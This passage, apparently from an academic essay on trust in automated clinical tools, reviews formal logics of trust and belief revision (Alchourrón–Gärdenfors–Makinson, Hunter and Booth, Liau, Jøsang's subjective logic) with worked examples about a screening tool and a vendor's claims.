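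The distinction between relying on a system out of habit and deciding to rely on it is still useful for a theory of explanation. A nurse who has used the screening tool for years may never have asked herself how likely it is to meet its contract. A notice listing its known failures might lead her to rely on it less, even if the failures are rarer than she would have guessed. An experimenter would record a loss of trust, although the notice may have led her to make her first decision about whether to rely on the tool. The threshold calculation applies only when someone is making such a decision, so it cannot describe every way people come to rely on machines.

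### Logics of trust and belief revision

Logicians have proposed rules for trust and belief that are general enough to apply to any agent. In the standard theory of belief revision, which Gärdenfors developed with Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson, an agent who receives new information accepts it and gives up as few old beliefs as possible to remain consistent. The ophthalmologist can use this theory to work out which other beliefs to change once she has accepted the vendor's report, but not to decide whether to accept it.

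Aaron Hunter and Richard Booth add a step before the listener revises her beliefs. She groups together the situations that she thinks the source cannot tell apart, then weakens the report so that it no longer distinguishes between them. Suppose the vendor says that the tool works with both the hospital's camera and the clinic's, but the ophthalmologist thinks the vendor could have tested it only with the hospital's. In her view, the vendor cannot tell a tool that works with both cameras from one that works only with the hospital's, so she concludes only that it works with the hospital's. This represents the limits of a source's competence well, but Hunter and Booth take her opinion of the vendor as given and do not say what kind of explanation should change it.

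Churn-Jung Liau's logic of trust has separate symbols for belief (B), receiving information (I) and trust (T). One of its rules is

B<sub>i</sub>I<sub>ij</sub>φ ∧ T<sub>ij</sub>φ → B<sub>i</sub>φ.

If i believes that j has told her φ, and i trusts j about φ, then i believes φ. This rule applies equally to a careful buyer and a gullible one, because it does not require j to deserve the trust.

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic allows for degrees of trust. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, and uses a base rate to turn the uncertain part into a probability. Suppose the ophthalmologist's trust in an auditor is 0.9 belief and 0.1 uncertainty, and the auditor's opinion that the tool is good is 0.95 belief and 0.05 uncertainty. Multiplying the two beliefs gives her 0.855 belief in the tool, and the remaining 0.145 is uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.8,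 her probability is 0.855 + 0.8 × 0.145, or about 0.97. If she hears the auditor's opinion through someone else she trusts to the same degree, her probability falls to about 0.95. As the chain gets longer, it approaches the base rate, which is a sensible way to handle part of the regress. But the calculation would be the same if the auditor were corrupt and she had wrongly set her belief in him at 0.9.

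These systems take trust in a source as given and derive what to believe about its message. The clinic has to do the reverse and infer from the highlights how far to trust the tool that produced them. It can do this with Bayes' rule by treating the tool's reliability as another unknown, but no logic can supply the error rates the calculation requires.
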